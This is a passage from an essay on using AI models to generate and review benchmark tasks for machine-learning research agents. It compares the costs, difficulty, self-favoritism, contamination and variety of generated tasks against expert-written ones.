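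Using an answer that already exists is safer. In Replica, a set of 242 training tasks and 68 test tasks, an agent has an hour to reproduce one figure from a published paper. Falck and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to find a figure and its caption and to remove the figure, which then serves as the reference. People inspected every task and rejected those where the figure was still partly visible, didn't show results or had the wrong caption. Each check probably takes minutes, since nobody has to repeat the research.

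This approach also lets a model build tasks it can't solve, because removing a figure is much easier than reproducing it. It works only for research that someone has already done.

For rubrics, the main danger is a requirement that is wrong. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026) describes one safeguard. A model first writes a hidden plan for solving the task. The system checks the plan's main factual claims against the files the agent will receive, then builds the rubric from the confirmed facts. This check should catch a requirement that refers to a missing file or a wrong number. It can't determine which results matter most, which is why OpenAI asked the papers' authors to help.

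Builders may also be able to write shorter rubrics because, as Starace and colleagues pointed out, a more reliable automated judge needs less detailed requirements. If a judge could handle requirements four times as broad, an average PaperBench rubric would need about 104 leaf requirements instead of 416, and people would have much less to write or review.

### Finding faults before people do

An AI agent can attempt a new task within minutes of its completion and find missing files, crashes and scoring functions that reject valid answers. When the agent fails the task itself, the result is harder to interpret, since the task may be broken or just difficult.

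MLE-Smith may therefore remove some of the hardest tasks by requiring a meaningful score. ML-AutoResearch avoids this by accepting tasks on which GPT-5 makes no improvement, but it probably accepts more worthless tasks as a result.

AI agents are imperfect substitutes for human testers. An agent may correctly guess a missing detail where a person would stop and ask, so the instructions can remain unclear. A person who has done similar research is also more likely than an agent to notice that a task is unrealistic.

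*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) uses AI review to prepare tasks for human review. A task's author uploads a draft and receives comments, suggested changes and a verdict like a conference reviewer's. The author can revise and resubmit as often as necessary. Only tasks that the AI reviewer accepts go to two human reviewers, who work independently. The AI reviewer's criteria are based on experts' experience, and the team can update them when the same fault keeps appearing.

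### Estimating how long tasks take

For long tasks, human baselines cost more than task design, so replacing the baselines could save more than automating the design. A commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* said researchers are working on one possible replacement, an AI system that judges a task's difficulty and converts its judgment into a human completion time.

To estimate how long a new task would take people, researchers would have the AI system rate tasks that people have already completed, then fit a curve relating the ratings to the times people took. If tasks rated 5 take people four hours and each extra point doubles the time, a new task rated 8 would take an estimated 4 × 2³, or 32, hours.

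The estimate assumes that the doubling continues beyond the measured tasks. If each point above 5 tripled the time instead, the task would take 4 × 3³, or 108 hours. METR has measured human times for very few long tasks, so it has little data to check this assumption for the tasks where the savings would be greatest. An AI judge might also rate tasks as difficult because AI systems find them difficult. The estimated times for those tasks would then be too long, and systems would seem to reach a limit at a certain task length when they were failing because they do that kind of work badly.

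The commenter gave no figures for accuracy. METR's own estimates are usually within a factor of four of a task's true length. An AI judge that did as well could replace those estimates at little cost, but it would have to be more accurate to replace baselines. Researchers could test it on completed baselines that they had kept out of the fitting.

The commenter also mentioned collecting human data in more scalable ways and using records of ordinary work, but expected that many of the new measures would not be in human hours.

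### When AI help saves money

Builders have to pay for rejected drafts as well as accepted ones. If they review every draft, AI generation is cheaper than expert writing when

$$\frac{\text{generation cost} + \text{review cost}}{\text{acceptance rate}} < \text{cost of an expert-written task}.$$

If a draft costs $50 to generate and $600 to review, and reviewers accept 20 percent of drafts, each accepted task takes five drafts on average and costs $3,250 (5 × $650).

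Using AI to generate simpler tasks saves a modest amount at best. Designing and implementing a TasteVal task costs about $3,570 in labor, so a generated task at $3,250 would be $320 cheaper. The expensive version of the earlier 20-task budget allows $17,000 per task for design, a reference solution and grading. If AI drafts could meet that standard for $3,250, they would save $13,750 per task, but such tasks would probably take longer to review and fail more often.

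Most of the $3,250 pays for review, so the price would still be $3,000 if generation were free. The $3,250 would fall to $1,625 at an acceptance rate of 40 percent and rise to $6,500 at 10 percent.

*EnactToM* (2026), a suite that tests whether AI agents can keep track of what others know, shows how rejected drafts raise the cost of each task. Generating one candidate task costs $0.74, but automatic checks reject most candidates, so the builders need about 13 attempts for each task they keep. The full cost per accepted task is $9.70. If a person had also spent an hour on every attempt at $100 an hour, each accepted task would have cost about $1,300.

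Automatic checks save the most money when they remove bad drafts before an expert sees them. In the $3,250 example, suppose that a free automatic check rejects 70 percent of drafts and that experts accept two thirds of the rest. The overall acceptance rate is still 20 percent, but experts now review 1.5 drafts per accepted task instead of five. In dollars, the cost is

$$\frac{50}{0.2} + \frac{600}{2/3} = 250 + 900 = 1{,}150.$$

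This assumes the check rejects only drafts the experts would have rejected. If it also rejects good but unusual tasks, the suite will be cheaper but less varied.

At $100 an hour, $600 pays for six hours of review. That may be enough time to read the code and question the scoring, but not for a person to complete an eight-hour task. A full quality-assurance run would add at least $800 for each task that passed the review.

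Other costs limit how much AI could save on a whole suite. Design, reference solutions and grading account for $80,000 of the $170,000 in the cheap version of the 20-task budget, and $340,000 of the $890,000 in the expensive one. If AI did this work for free, the totals would fall by 47 and 38 percent. If free, accurate estimates also replaced the human baselines, the totals would fall to $50,000 and $310,000. The rest is for infrastructure, computing and revision, which AI might also make cheaper.

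### Whether the tasks are good enough

A cheap task is useful in an evaluation only if it measures the same abilities as a good expert-written one. Qiang and colleagues tested this by running eight models on 50 of their generated tasks and 50 human-designed competitions. They rated each model on each set using Elo, a system from chess that turns wins and losses into a score. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.98.

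That correlation is partly due to the choice of models. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did much worse than the rest on both sets, which makes a high correlation more likely. Among the other six models, it is still about 0.92. The generated tasks are therefore good at ranking models on Kaggle-style competitions, but the comparison can't show how well they measure research ability, because both sets consisted of such competitions.

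#### Easier tasks

The clearest evidence that generated tasks are easier comes from physics. *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (2026) introduces Q-DevBench, which has 37 tasks prepared by experts. Its builders also used an automatic pipeline to make 47 tasks from papers and datasets that people had chosen, and had an expert review the results. Across nine AI setups, the average score was 1.88 out of 4 on the experts' tasks and 3.07 on the generated ones. The builders think the generated tasks were narrower and needed fewer judgments that build on one another, so they keep them as a separate set.

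Expert review did not prevent this difference. A reviewer can confirm that a task is correct without making it any harder.

The results of *ML-AutoResearch* seem to point the other way. The builders had GPT-5 attempt each of the 555 tasks up to 256 times:

| GPT-5's results | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Improved the starting method consistently | 175 | 31.5% |
| Improved it in some attempts | 185 | 33.3% |
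| Produced valid solutions but never improved it | 123 | 22.2% |
| Never produced a valid solution | 72 | 13.0% |

GPT-5 wrote 195 tasks on which it never made progress. Bad luck alone is unlikely to explain this, because even with a 2 percent chance of success per attempt, the model would fail 256 times in a row less than 1 percent of the time.

But the tasks may not be hard in a useful way. The starting method may already be about as good as the data allows, or the scoring script may be faulty. Without reference solutions, it's impossible to tell these cases from difficult research by looking at the results. Experts could check a sample. Reviewing 20 of the 195 tasks at six hours each would take 120 hours and cost $12,000 at $100 an hour.

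*Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) offers better evidence that generated tasks can be challenging. On 64 tasks randomly chosen from its collection, models already known to be stronger clearly beat weaker ones, which wouldn't happen if the tasks were trivial or impossible for every model. However, the tasks use very small datasets to make training fast, so they leave out the difficulties of working with large ones.

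#### Favoring the model that wrote them

A model may write tasks that suit its own knowledge and habits, which would give it an unfair advantage, and perhaps also help other models from the same company. The ratings from MLE-Smith, where GPT-5 wrote the generated tasks, allow a rough check:

| Model | Company | Rating on human-designed tasks | Rating on GPT-5's tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 1,255 | 1,180 |
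| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 1,147 | 1,079 |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | 1,068 | 1,098 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek | 1,065 | 1,059 |
| o3-mini | OpenAI | 1,012 | 1,003 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek | 991 | 1,030 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 777 | 809 |
| GPT-4o-mini | OpenAI | 687 | 742 |

Three of the four OpenAI models have higher ratings on GPT-5's tasks, and both Google models have lower ones. On average, the OpenAI models gain 27 points and the Google models lose 71.

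Most of the OpenAI gain can be explained by the narrower spread of ratings on the generated tasks, which raises weak models' ratings and lowers strong models' ratings whatever company made them. After adjusting for this with a straight line fitted through the eight pairs of ratings, the OpenAI models do only about 3 points better than expected, and the Google models about 28 points worse. With so few models, that is weak evidence of favoritism. Gemini 2.5 Pro also did badly only on generated tasks with text or tables, where its rating was about 1,000, compared with above 1,300 on those with images, audio or video. A general bias toward OpenAI's models would probably have lowered its ratings on those tasks too.

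GPT-5 was not among the eight models, so the comparison doesn't show whether a model does better on its own tasks. To find out, builders could have two models, A and B, write tasks independently and then attempt both sets. The advantage from authorship is A's lead over B on A's tasks minus A's lead over B on B's tasks. If A leads by 0.05 on its own tasks and trails by 0.05 on B's, the advantage is 0.10. If A leads by the same amount on both sets, the advantage is zero, and A is the better model regardless of who wrote the tasks.

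The narrower spread of ratings is itself a weakness. It is most noticeable on the 17 generated tasks that use text or tables, where the best and worst models are only 222 points apart, so the best would be expected to beat the worst about 78 percent of the time. On the human-designed language tasks, the gap is 741 points, or about 99 percent. If this pattern holds for other models, builders would need more generated tasks to detect the same difference in ability.

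#### Familiar problems and too little variety

Many generated tasks would not count as original. The datasets behind MLE-Smith's 50 test tasks include LibriSpeech, a standard collection of recorded speech, and a set of CNN and Daily Mail articles that researchers have long used to test summarization. The prediction problem may be new, but models have probably seen a lot of code for these datasets. The hidden test answers also come from public data, so an agent with internet access might download them.

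OpenMLE-Gym leaves out competitions that are in MLE-bench, so that MLE-bench remains a fair test for models trained on OpenMLE-Gym. This doesn't make OpenMLE-Gym's own tasks original. Replica uses famous papers because they are easier for people to grade, but models are also more likely to have memorized their results.

Models also tend to produce many tasks of the same few kinds. Classification and regression, in which a model predicts a category or a number, make up 87 percent of OpenMLE-Gym. Its builders say that automatically chosen objectives vary more in quality than human-designed ones. MLE-Smith's 606 tasks use only 224 datasets, and similar tasks add less information than independent ones.

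The choice of starting material may matter more than the number of tasks. *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* (2026) used a language model to turn three job advertisements, in finance, robotics and drug research, into 30 open-ended research tasks. Job advertisements are a sensible source of realistic work, but ten tasks from one advertisement are unlikely to cover a whole field. An expert who wrote 30 short, unrelated ideas for a model to develop might add more variety in a few hours than the model could by generating hundreds of variations.

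### What stronger models might change

The best models of 2026 are far more capable than o1, so o1's failure to write rubrics is poor evidence about what AI can do now. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human experts' scores on TasteVal with less than half the compute, and much of its skill in choosing experiments should also be useful for designing tasks. Today's models may well be able to draft a reliable rubric or find a subtle fault in a scoring function.

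The main construction figures come from work that used 2025 models. MLE-Smith and *ML-AutoResearch* used GPT-5, and Replica used Gemini 2.5 Pro. With newer models, acceptance rates could be higher and drafts could need less review, but these figures don't measure that.

Stronger models also make useful tasks harder to build, because the tasks have to challenge them. A model that can design better tasks can usually solve harder ones too, so the number of useful tasks it produces may not rise as fast as its ability.

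No one seems to have published a measurement of how much expert time 2026 models save in building original machine learning research tasks. Qiang and colleagues say their pipeline is far faster than human experts, but they did not time any experts. The $0.78 also pays for much less than an expert-built research task usually includes.

A direct test would be affordable. Builders could randomly assign 20 task ideas to experts working with or without AI help, record all the hours spent on writing and review, and have other experts look for faults without knowing which tasks had AI help. If each task took 30 hours without help, the ten unassisted tasks would cost about $36,000 at TasteVal's rate. OpenAI could run a cheaper test on rubrics, because it has kept some PaperBench papers private. A current model could draft rubrics for those papers, and the papers' authors could correct the drafts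 and record how long that took.
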